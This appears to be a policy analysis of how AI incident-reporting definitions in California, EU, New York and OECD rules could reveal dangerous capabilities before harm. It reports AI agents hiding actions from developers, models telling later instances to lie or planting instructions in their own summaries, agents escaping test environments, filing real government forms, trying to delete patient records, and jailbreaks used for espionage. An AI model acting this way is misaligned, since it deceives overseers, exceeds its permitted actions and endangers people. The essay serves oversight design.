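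### When the first use is a catastrophe

Near-miss reporting fails when a capability is likely to cause a catastrophe the first time it appears. If the probability of that is p, the chance of a warning is at most 1 − p, even if companies report every harmless appearance. When p is 90%, they would get a warning in at most one case in ten.

Suppose a model becomes able to help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The user has no reason to tell anyone, and the developer's monitoring software may mistake the model's answers for ordinary biology. The first event an outsider could recognise might be an outbreak. The same problem would arise if an AI system that intended harm waited until it was likely to succeed, since it would avoid the failed attempts that could otherwise be reported.

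Even if p is only 0.1%, harm would come before any report in about 2% of cases when r is 5%. A company might accept that risk for a lost database, but hardly for an event that could kill thousands of people.

Testing can lower p by letting a capability appear where it should do little damage. If the break-in agent first uses its method on practice machines, an engineer can discover the method without anyone losing data. But this depends on the test environment staying closed, and OpenAI's did not stay closed.

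## What wording has been proposed to catch dangers earlier?

Researchers have proposed several reporting triggers that do not require harm, including a weakened safety claim, a dangerous capability, a flaw that an outsider finds, and a short list of alarming events. Most still depend on the developer to notice the danger. In September 2026, California's governor asked for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident, but the legislature has not changed the law.

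### How far official rules cover near misses

Few governments collect reports of near misses involving AI. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, used public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. It found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven of them, had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

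Even fewer may collect near misses, because the assessment combines them with incidents in a single indicator. Its glossary defines an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury or property loss, which excludes near misses.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that no binding AI framework required near-miss reporting as of April 2026. The closest was SB 53's provision on deception, which can apply without confirmed harm. They argue for a legal duty to report near misses because developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard and have the least incentive to report it. The people who could judge the harm often don't see the event that led to it.

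### An event that weakens a safety claim

Ortega's proposal ties reporting to what a developer claimed about its system before release. The developer would first write a "national security case", a safety case limited to extreme threats such as biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in that document.

One of Ortega's examples is the claim that a system cannot meaningfully help someone with technical skills but no security expertise to secretly intercept the communications of critical infrastructure. The developer could support this claim with a "human uplift" study, which compares people who have the system's help with people who don't. Suppose 4 of 40 participants succeed in each group. The developer includes the claim and the result in its case and releases the system.

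Some months later, the developer discovers that an attacker is using the system for guidance on intercepting communications at an electricity substation. The claim now looks false, so the developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours, by emergency phone line or on a standard form. This duty applies whether or not the substation is still working.

Both of Ortega's worked examples begin with an attacker, but a new test result could also weaken a claim. Suppose the developer gives the system a memory and repeats the study, and 14 of 40 people now succeed with its help while 4 of 40 still succeed without it. The developer's argument for releasing the system no longer holds. This situation is close to the "unanalyzed condition" in nuclear rules.

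If only 6 of the 40 had succeeded, the difference could easily be due to chance, though the result would still weaken the claim slightly. Ortega leaves the standard of evidence to future research. The nuclear rule applies only when safety is significantly worse. Without a similar limit, Ortega's wording could make almost any disappointing test result reportable.

The proposal's main advantage is speed. Ortega objects that the OECD's phrase "could plausibly lead to" gives a developer's staff no clear procedure. If they learn that someone will use their system to flood a water treatment plant's computers with traffic, they may have no expert on call who can say how bad that would be. Under Ortega's scheme, the developer does much of this assessment before release.

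The second example shows why the kind of claim matters. The developer admits that its system can help with cyberattacks but claims that its safeguards will prevent this use. An attacker gets past the safeguards and uses the system to prepare convincing fraudulent emails to electricity grid employees. The developer reports this six hours after discovering it, and the agency warns the grid's operators. But as under the EU's Code of Practice, a claim that rests on safeguards can remain true even if the system becomes much better at hacking.

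Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released systems, so it would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too. A more basic weakness is that developers write the claims themselves, and Ortega concedes that they would have fewer incidents to report if they made fewer claims.

### Reporting a capability as such

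Other proposals do not require an event. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt and colleagues argue that developers should report safety information to trusted actors in government and industry. They say that incident databases do not track anticipated risks, vulnerabilities or near misses. This criticism is too harsh on the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports of near harm and lists some hazards as "issues". "Safety information" is broad enough to include a worrying test result, but it is so loosely defined that a regulator could hardly fine a company for withholding it.

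A more specific 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers "dual-use capabilities", meaning skills that are useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Developers and outside testers who found evidence of a dangerous capability would tell a government coordinator, which would pass the information to agencies that could prepare defences. It is hard to decide when a useful skill has become dangerous enough to report. For example, if an agent finds slightly more weak points in its owner's network each month, there may never be an obvious time to report it.

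AI companies already have a private arrangement of this kind. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The agreement does not require them to inform any government. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the forum, but Anthropic searched its test records only after OpenAI's public disclosure in July 2026, so anything they had shared privately did not prompt an earlier search.

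Some developers have also made promises to governments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), which compares these promises by company, found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, but did find a relevant commitment in the company's safety framework. If a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an "unmitigated and material" risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share information with authorities. The company itself decides whether its safeguards have mitigated the risk, so it could discover a dangerous capability without telling anyone.

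In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SB 53 did not make this discovery reportable as an incident. The announcement shows that a developer can disclose a dangerous capability without explaining how to use it, but it is weak evidence of what developers would normally do because it came a month after a public embarrassment.

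### Flaws that outsiders find

All of these schemes rely mainly on the developer to find the danger. In 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed making more use of outside researchers, borrowing from the programmes that software companies use to receive reports of security bugs. They recommend a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, and a legal safe harbour to protect researchers who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules.

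Researchers report a flaw to the developer when they discover it, whether or not it has caused harm. A shared system then passes the report to other companies that the flaw may affect. Sharing matters because a trick for getting past one model's safeguards often works on another company's model.

The scheme could reveal dangers that the developer has not looked for, but outsiders can usually test only what a company has released. They could not have examined OpenAI's research model, and they cannot read the notes that a customer's agent keeps on a private server. A flaw is also different from a capability, so a researcher who finds that an agent has become very good at its assigned job of searching for weak points may not see this as a flaw.

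### A narrow duty and a wide channel

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed in 2024 to combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Wei and Heim suggest that learning and accountability may need separate systems, as in aviation. With separate systems, the law could require companies to report a few clearly defined events and fine companies that failed to do so. Employees, customers and testers could report anything else that worried them to a body with no power to punish.

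This makes the legal definition much easier to write, because the mandatory part no longer has to cover every warning sign. But a company could discourage its staff from using the voluntary channel, so the proposal would need strong protection for people who report.

The US federal government began work on a reporting process in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the case that preceded it. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

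Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. A White House task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and appointed a defence official, Emil Michael, to design a process for reporting "breaches, hacks, and other incidents". The visa applications were neither a breach nor a hack in the usual sense, so whether developers would have to report a similar case depends on what "other incidents" means. The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

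### Triggers for an international alert

Gomez and colleagues asked which incidents should lead to an international response. They wrote eight criteria, arranged them as a flowchart and tried them on ten cases. The flowchart classifies each case as "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

Two of the criteria can be met before harm occurs. The first requires immediate escalation if an AI system helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if a model's weights leave the developer's control, or if the developer loses control of a model. Similarly, the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads. The second triggers an alert after a near miss that reveals a weakness in other systems or countries.

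| Case | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code to speed up espionage | Escalate | Serious enough for immediate escalation |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Limited harm, but potentially severe if attackers had used them |
| An alleged plot to make ricin, a poison | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
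| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI might have revealed the danger but did not cause it |

The last result shows how a causation test can exclude a warning. OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the conversations, but under the criteria, the AI only revealed the danger and did not cause it. A separate duty to report threats to life might suit such a case better.

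Gomez and colleagues would allow escalation before harm occurs only when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The theft of a model's weights is a good example.

The evidence for the criteria is limited. The people who wrote them also chose the ten cases and judged the results, and they acknowledge that others might have judged differently. Two of the cases they escalated, involving sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, did not reach the required severity in any single category and passed only after the assessors grouped many smaller harms together. The paper also does not name an international body to receive the reports.

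EU financial rules already require banks to group computer incidents with the same root cause, and a similar rule for AI could turn a hundred small failures into one informative report. For continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting unusual changes rather than individual cases. About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of risk such as suicidal thoughts, so reporting each case would be of little use, but a sudden rise could be reportable.

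### California's proposals after the break-ins

OpenAI, which had lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, asked on 21 August 2026 for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and follow stricter cybersecurity rules.

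The proposal Quiroz-Gutierrez describes would not change the definition of a critical safety incident. Monitoring could still make a large difference, because Anthropic took about three months to discover its first break-in. But if the definition stayed the same, developers would discover more break-ins that caused no harm and would not have to report them. The article also quotes an expert who thinks the rules could protect OpenAI's lead because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford.

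On 18 September, Governor Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told a state agency to advise by 16 November on several possible amendments. One would update the definition of critical safety incidents "to include a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported.

The simplest change would be to delete "causing death or bodily injury" from the existing provision on loss of control. The provision would then probably cover the Hugging Face break-in, but it would be unclear whether it covered Anthropic's break-ins and the visa applications unless the legislature also defined "loss of control". Even a broad definition would probably not cover a capability that somebody finds in a test, because nobody has lost control of anything.

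Outside government, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, advises California to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence so that lawmakers neither act blindly nor wait too long. This is a good argument for a wider definition, though the report's summary does not propose one. According to the summary, California also has to decide early how to sort incoming incident reports.

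Newsom's office announced the agency's recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). One is to "expand safety incident reporting", but the announcement gives no new definition. Others would let the state set baseline safety standards, order the shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The announcement cites "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. If that count is roughly right, a duty to report such escapes would be manageable.

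None of this has changed what developers must report. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Federal rules could also affect what California learns. SB 53 lets developers follow federal reporting standards instead of the state's if the Office of Emergency Services recognises them as at least as strict. The text on Counsel Stack does not require those standards to include any report to California. If the federal government made its new process binding, the state might receive fewer reports than it does now, even if developers were reporting more.

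### Objections and replies

To stop developers from making too few claims, Ortega suggests that the agency review each safety case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system "does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". Almost any serious cyber incident would weaken that claim, even if the developer had not foreseen how it would happen. But staff would then have to decide what counts as "unacceptable", which is much like deciding what is "plausible" under the OECD's definition. A safety case probably needs both broad claims, to catch surprises, and narrow ones that a test can disprove.

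Independent checking is a more convincing reply. In his order, Newsom asked whether independent organisations should verify developers' risk assessments and work inside their laboratories, and the November recommendations would make outside testing compulsory. California has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving such organisations, so these checks could be slow to start. The organisations would also need records to examine, and LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require incident reports but do not specify what evidence developers must keep.

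Reports could also spread dangerous knowledge. A detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen might be as dangerous as the model. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting incident reports from California's public records law and requiring officials to consider security risks before sharing the reports. Developers could also leave the method out of a first report and state which safety claim failed and how serious the failure was. A few cleared specialists could examine the details at the developer's office.

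Secrecy, however, can keep other developers from getting the technical detail they need to check their own models. Software companies often solve this by repairing a weakness before anyone publishes it. That works less well for a capability, which a developer may not be able to remove from a model, and it doesn't work at all for a model whose weights anyone can download.

Companies can also deliberately stay below a threshold. If the law required a report when a model succeeded in half of a set of hacking tasks, a developer could give it fewer attempts or worse tools and record 48%. Harm thresholds leave gaps too. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a data breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls far below SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

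EU financial rules make reporting harder to avoid because they use several measures, including the number of clients affected, how long a disruption lasts and whether it costs more than €100,000. A bank that keeps one figure low may still exceed the threshold for another. These measures all describe the effects of an incident, so they cannot be applied directly to a capability that nobody has used. For capabilities, the law could specify how many attempts and which tools a model must be given in a test, and let an outside tester repeat it. The tester would have to update the method as models gained new tools and memory.

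## Which definitions would reveal a new capability before anyone is harmed?

A definition makes a new capability reportable before it causes harm only if it covers dangerous conditions, or safety assumptions that have proved false. Definitions that add only near misses still require an event to occur. Even the broader definitions work only if somebody tests or monitors the system after its release.

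### Three discoveries after release

In the *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, OpenAI described its safety tests of GPT-5 and concluded that the model did not reach the company's threshold for high cyber risk. In simulated attacks on networks, GPT-5 could not complete even the easy scenarios unaided.

Eight days later XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, published a very different result on its blog. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) describes how the company put GPT-5 into its existing agent software, which gives a model specialised tools, other agents to work with and a central coordinator. The agent's success rate on internal tests rose from 55% with earlier models to 79%, and it broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time. The targets came from HackerOne, a platform where companies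 invite such attacks, so the discovery apparently harmed nobody. XBOW had a product to promote, but its result doesn't contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI had warned that its figures were probably "lower bounds on model capability", because better software around the model could improve them.

In another case, harm came first. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its AI for espionage, which it disclosed that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), which calls the campaign the first large cyberattack that AI carried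 out without major human intervention. SB 53 was not yet in force, and it probably would not have applied anyway, since there were no known injuries and no known damage near $1 billion.

The third case concerns biological weapons. OpenAI internally classified GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation. Staff kept finding dangerous answers after the release. Hundreds of users had asked about biological weapons or poisons, and experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some answers "deadly accurate", according to Pearl (2026), *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and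 no law required it to. OpenAI says it refers queries to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible.

No one is known to have been harmed in the third case, but the public learned of it about a year late, and only because current and former employees talked to journalists. XBOW's discovery became public in about a week. The difference may be partly commercial, because a security company can sell its product's hacking ability, but no chatbot company wants to advertise that its product can help with poisons. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to work worst for the capabilities that worry people most.

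### Five scenarios and nine definitions

These cases differ in too many ways to show what each definition would do. Five invented scenarios, in which nobody has been harmed, make the definitions easier to compare.

- The break-in agent described earlier now completes attacks on practice machines that it failed at release. Its logs show this, but it hasn't attacked anyone.
- An outside tester finds that a chatbot gives much better help with dangerous pathogens than its developer's tests found at release.
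- An agent hides some of its actions from its developer in ordinary use.
- An agent that is clearing out a hospital's computer storage tries to delete the patient records, and a permission check blocks the command.
- One customer's copy of an office agent has worked out how to break into networks and keeps the method in its memory. No other copy can do this.

The table assumes that whoever has to report already knows the facts, that the postponed EU duties apply, that each law covers the company and the model involved, and that any safety case relied on the tests at release. The OECD's definition and the recurrence test do not require AI companies to report anything, so those rows show what would happen if an AI law adopted them.

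| Definition | New hacking skill | Help with pathogens | Hidden actions | Blocked deletion | One customer's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incident | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, duty to notify a risk | No | No | Depends | Probably not | Depends |
| SB 53, three harm provisions | No | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53, deception provision | No | No | Depends | No | No |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Probably not | Depends | Depends | Probably not | Probably not |
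| OECD hazard | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Recurrence test | Probably not | Depends | Depends | Probably | Probably not |
| Confidential voluntary channel | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Safety-case trigger | Yes | Yes | Probably | Depends | Depends |

In the EU, the duty to notify a risk depends mostly on what the customer uses the agent for. An agent that hides its actions would probably be reportable if it ranked job applicants, because recruitment is a high-risk use, but would not be if it wrote advertisements.

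### Help with pathogens

Under the original RAISE Act, the developer might have to report the pathogen finding as a critical failure of a technical control if the tester got past a filter meant to block such answers. A chatbot with no filter could escape the duty despite being less protected, because no control failed. The recurrence test has the same weakness, because a chatbot not designed to refuse has not malfunctioned by answering.

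The finding can also be classified too severely. In the OECD's automated monitor, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) covers the OpenAI story and labels it an incident "rather than a hazard", although it reports no injury. The AI-generated label looks wrong under the OECD's own definition, since dangerous instructions could lead to harm but the entry does not show that they did. The monitor gave a similar story the same label in April, with somewhat better reason, since *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) also mentions the arrest of someone who planned an attack after consulting AI.

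Deciding what counts as new help is harder. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly available in a similar form, and Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. A tester who finds an accurate answer therefore hasn't shown that the chatbot makes an attack easier. Showing that would take a human uplift study in which the comparison group had the internet and a library.

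A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen without an agreed comparison. The US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic had to disable both for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the reason to be a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that had led to harm.

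*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order 18 days later, after its researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic then proposed a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A finding scores 0 if a publicly available tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time without extra expert help. A reporting rule for pathogens could use a similar comparison, although a developer that proposes its own scale has an interest in low scores.

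Outside testers usually report to the AI company. One company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release, and the chatbot explained to him how to plan a biological attack, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). The company added safeguards, but Relman considered them insufficient, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). None of the laws in the table would have required him to tell an authority. He eventually spoke to the New York Times, but a newspaper is not a suitable place to publish the technical details. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who also tests chatbots, found some of their answers too dangerous to share, according to MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. A confidential channel to cleared specialists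 would be more useful in this scenario than in any of the others.

### Hidden actions

SB 53's deception provision was written for cases like the agent that hides its actions, but it applies only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Several recent cases show how hard that is to judge. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six kinds of misbehaviour by its models over the previous six months. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes how models had told later instances of themselves to lie, invented a citation, and tried to use an exposed API key, which works like a password for software. In 27 cases during training, an unreleased model had in effect planted instructions for itself in the summaries it wrote to continue a long task.

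The invented citation would not count under SB 53, because it was not an attempt to get around OpenAI's controls. An instruction to lie might count if the purpose was to defeat monitoring. The exclusion for tests would not cover the cases from training. But it would be hard to show from any of these examples that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

A safety case would make this judgement easier. If OpenAI had argued that a model was safe because its summaries gave an honest record of its work, the planted instructions would directly weaken that argument, and nobody would have to estimate how many people might die. The original RAISE Act falls between the two because it did not require a material increase in risk, but the developer would still have had to connect the planted instructions to critical harm.

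OpenAI's new framework for publishing such cases has a lower threshold than SB 53 in one respect. The company says it will publish soon after observing misbehaviour, even if it has not "fully explained or mitigated" the problem. A law could sensibly require the same.

But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and it announced the framework only after outsiders had exposed an undisclosed case. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the agents' deleted posts on the German wiki from its edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

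### The blocked deletion

Near-miss definitions work best for the blocked deletion, because the intended result is obvious and the hospital has a log entry showing that the event happened and when. The OECD's definition of a hazard clearly covers this event.

The recurrence test is harder to apply, because the permission check might block the next attempt too. But the American rule on medical devices also covers similar products, so the developer would have to consider other hospitals as well as the one where the check worked. Another hospital might have given the agent full administrator rights, and losing its patient records could easily lead to a death or serious injury. On that reading, the developer would probably have to report the blocked attempt.

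The original RAISE Act probably would not cover the event. The Act listed this kind of behaviour, since nobody asked the agent to delete patient records, but the control worked. The loss of one hospital's records is also far below the Act's threshold for critical harm.

The attempted deletion would be reportable under a safety case that relied on the agent never issuing such a command, but not under one that relied on the permission check, which worked. The second safety case would perversely let the developer stay silent even if the agent had started trying to delete records every week. A developer could avoid this by stating how often it expected the check to be needed, so that a higher rate would be reportable. European device makers must similarly report an unexpected rise in minor incidents.

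### One customer's copy

A customer can end up with an AI capability the developer never sold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "capability creep" and gives the example of a customer-service agent that writes itself a tool for sending bulk email. An agent that works out how to break into networks is a more dangerous example.

The customer would have no duty to report under California's law. A developer that learned of the skill could point out that the definition of catastrophic risk on Counsel Stack excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. The developer could then argue that the memory software supplied the method. The argument would be weak if the model had written the notes itself, but the dispute could take a long time to settle.

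The EU's AI Act does give duties to customers who deploy high-risk systems. But Riegler and colleagues argue that its categories of provider, deployer, importer and distributor don't clearly cover a company that builds a "harness" around someone else's model, meaning the tools, instructions and memory that turn the model into an agent. They want the duty to assess dangerous capabilities to fall on whoever controls the system, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do.

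This principle suits XBOW, which built its own harness and knew what it was for. It is harder to apply to the office agent. The customer controls the memory but may not understand what the notes enable the agent to do. The developer could foresee that some agents would learn to hack but cannot observe this one. The agent also did much of the shaping itself. It might be most practical for the customer to report what it finds and for the developer to provide the means of finding it.

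A safety case would cover the customer's copy only if it made claims about agents with accumulated memories. Ortega puts the duty to report on the provider but adds that customers and other developers may also need a way to report. In this scenario, their reports would matter more than the provider's.

### Why a latent capability needs a different trigger

The two definitions that require harm cover none of the five scenarios. Including near misses helps with the blocked deletion, and sometimes with the hidden actions, because in both an agent did something it should not have. It helps little with the new hacking skill or the customer's copy, where the only change is in what the agent can do.

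A definition that makes incidents reportable only after an event leaves the timing of the first warning about a latent capability to chance. This is risky because the first event could be a catastrophe.

To reveal a danger before it causes harm, the law has to make the dangerous condition itself reportable. Ortega describes how a nuclear operator in Connecticut notified the US regulator in 2024 because one plant's secondary containment, which would help hold in radiation after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours. There was no sign that a meltdown would occur, but the operator had to report because the plant was less protected than it should have been.

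For AI, lawmakers could define such a condition by naming capabilities in advance. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute has a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. According to Riegler and colleagues, the first model to complete it was a preview that Anthropic announced in April 2026, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If a rule required a report whenever a model or agent newly completed this simulation, there would be little dispute about when to report. But the rule would soon produce pointless reports if every new model could complete the simulation.

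A trigger based on a broken safety assumption adapts better. Once a developer has reported a new capability and updated its assessment, it doesn't have to report the same capability again. The trigger also covers capabilities that nobody listed, if the developer's safety argument depended on the model not having them.

This trigger works poorly when a developer carefully hedges its claims. OpenAI had described its GPT-5 results as lower bounds, so XBOW's much better results did not contradict any assumption about what the model could do with more help. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 did not meet the threshold for high cyber risk was firmer, but XBOW's figures do not show whether the model crossed that threshold. A law could use both triggers by listing a few capabilities that are always reportable and requiring reports of anything else that seriously undermines the safety case.

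The OECD's definition of a hazard probably covers all five scenarios, but only because it excludes very little. Almost every model that is better at programming could plausibly help someone cause harm, so a company would have to report most of its new products or decide for itself which ones mattered. A confidential voluntary channel can use a definition this broad because nobody breaks the law by leaving something out, but for the same reason it cannot guarantee that anyone will report.

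In its dispute with the US government, Anthropic argued that recalling models over findings as narrow as this one would essentially stop all companies from releasing new ones. A duty to report would be much less of a burden than a recall. But developers who expect a report to shut down their product the same day will be less willing to look for anything they might have to report, which is a reason to keep reports separate from penalties.

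### Who would test, and who would watch?

The table applies only if somebody already knows about the capability. In practice, discovering it is the hardest part, and Ortega leaves open how actively developers should search for incidents. A legal trigger for reporting would also need a duty to test, with some detail about how often and how thoroughly.

A small test can miss a skill that an agent already has. If an agent succeeds at an attack in 10% of its attempts, a test of ten attempts will miss the skill about 35% of the time, and a test of thirty will miss it about 4% of the time. An agent that can try thousands of times in use may therefore appear to have gained a new capability when the original test was too short to detect it.

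How people test a model also affects what they find. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which found that on certain agent tasks the tools and method affected results much more than the version of the model did. Riegler and colleagues cite another study in which the same model solved between 20% and 80% of 89 tasks, depending on the harness (the software around the model). Retesting the model alone would reveal little about what a customer's agent can do, so testers need to examine the whole system, including its current tools and memory.

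Some developers have promised to retest their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to check at least every six months for new capabilities from further training and tools. If checks were six months apart and a dangerous capability was equally likely to appear at any point between them, it would go unnoticed for three months on average. The same review gave the company no credit for outside scrutiny of its test methods, because its framework did not mention any.

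Watching a system in use can reveal what tests miss. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had not caught. It paused access, wrote new tests and started monitoring whole sequences of actions before it let staff use the model again. The persistence that helped the model with difficult mathematics also gave it more opportunities to do things that users did not want, as Tarre (2026) explains in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*. These were failures of behaviour rather than new skills, but the example shows that monitoring can prompt a developer to act.

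Monitoring for new skills is harder, because nothing looks wrong. OpenAI uses AI models to search old ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user became unhappy, and then to assess whether the chatbot's behaviour was the cause. This is a good way to find unknown misbehaviour, but it would probably miss the break-in agent, because its owner would be pleased with its progress. OpenAI also searches only conversations where users' settings allow it.

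Anthropic went further with Fable 5 and required 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could study jailbreaks. It said this policy had real drawbacks with customers. Thirty days may be enough to investigate a single attack, but a skill can take longer to build up, and by then the developer may have deleted the early records.

For the office agent, the customer is in the best position to look for new capabilities, and some memory systems would make this fairly easy. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that stores each new skill with a description and a history of its use, and tests the skill before using it again. A customer could read this catalogue in an afternoon. The tests check whether a skill works, so someone would have to add a check for whether it is dangerous. Other agents keep less orderly notes, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that existing memory systems may not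 let investigators trace what happened.

Developers could give customers a standard safety test to run on their own copy of an agent. The agent could take the test after it had stored a certain number of new skills, or when its success rate suddenly rose, and the customer could send back only the result. The developer could then learn, without seeing the customer's files, that a copy had become able to break into networks. Small customers would probably ignore the test unless it ran automatically. The developer would also have to keep the test's contents out of the agent's memory, since an agent that remembered earlier tests could score better or worse for reasons unrelated to its abilities.
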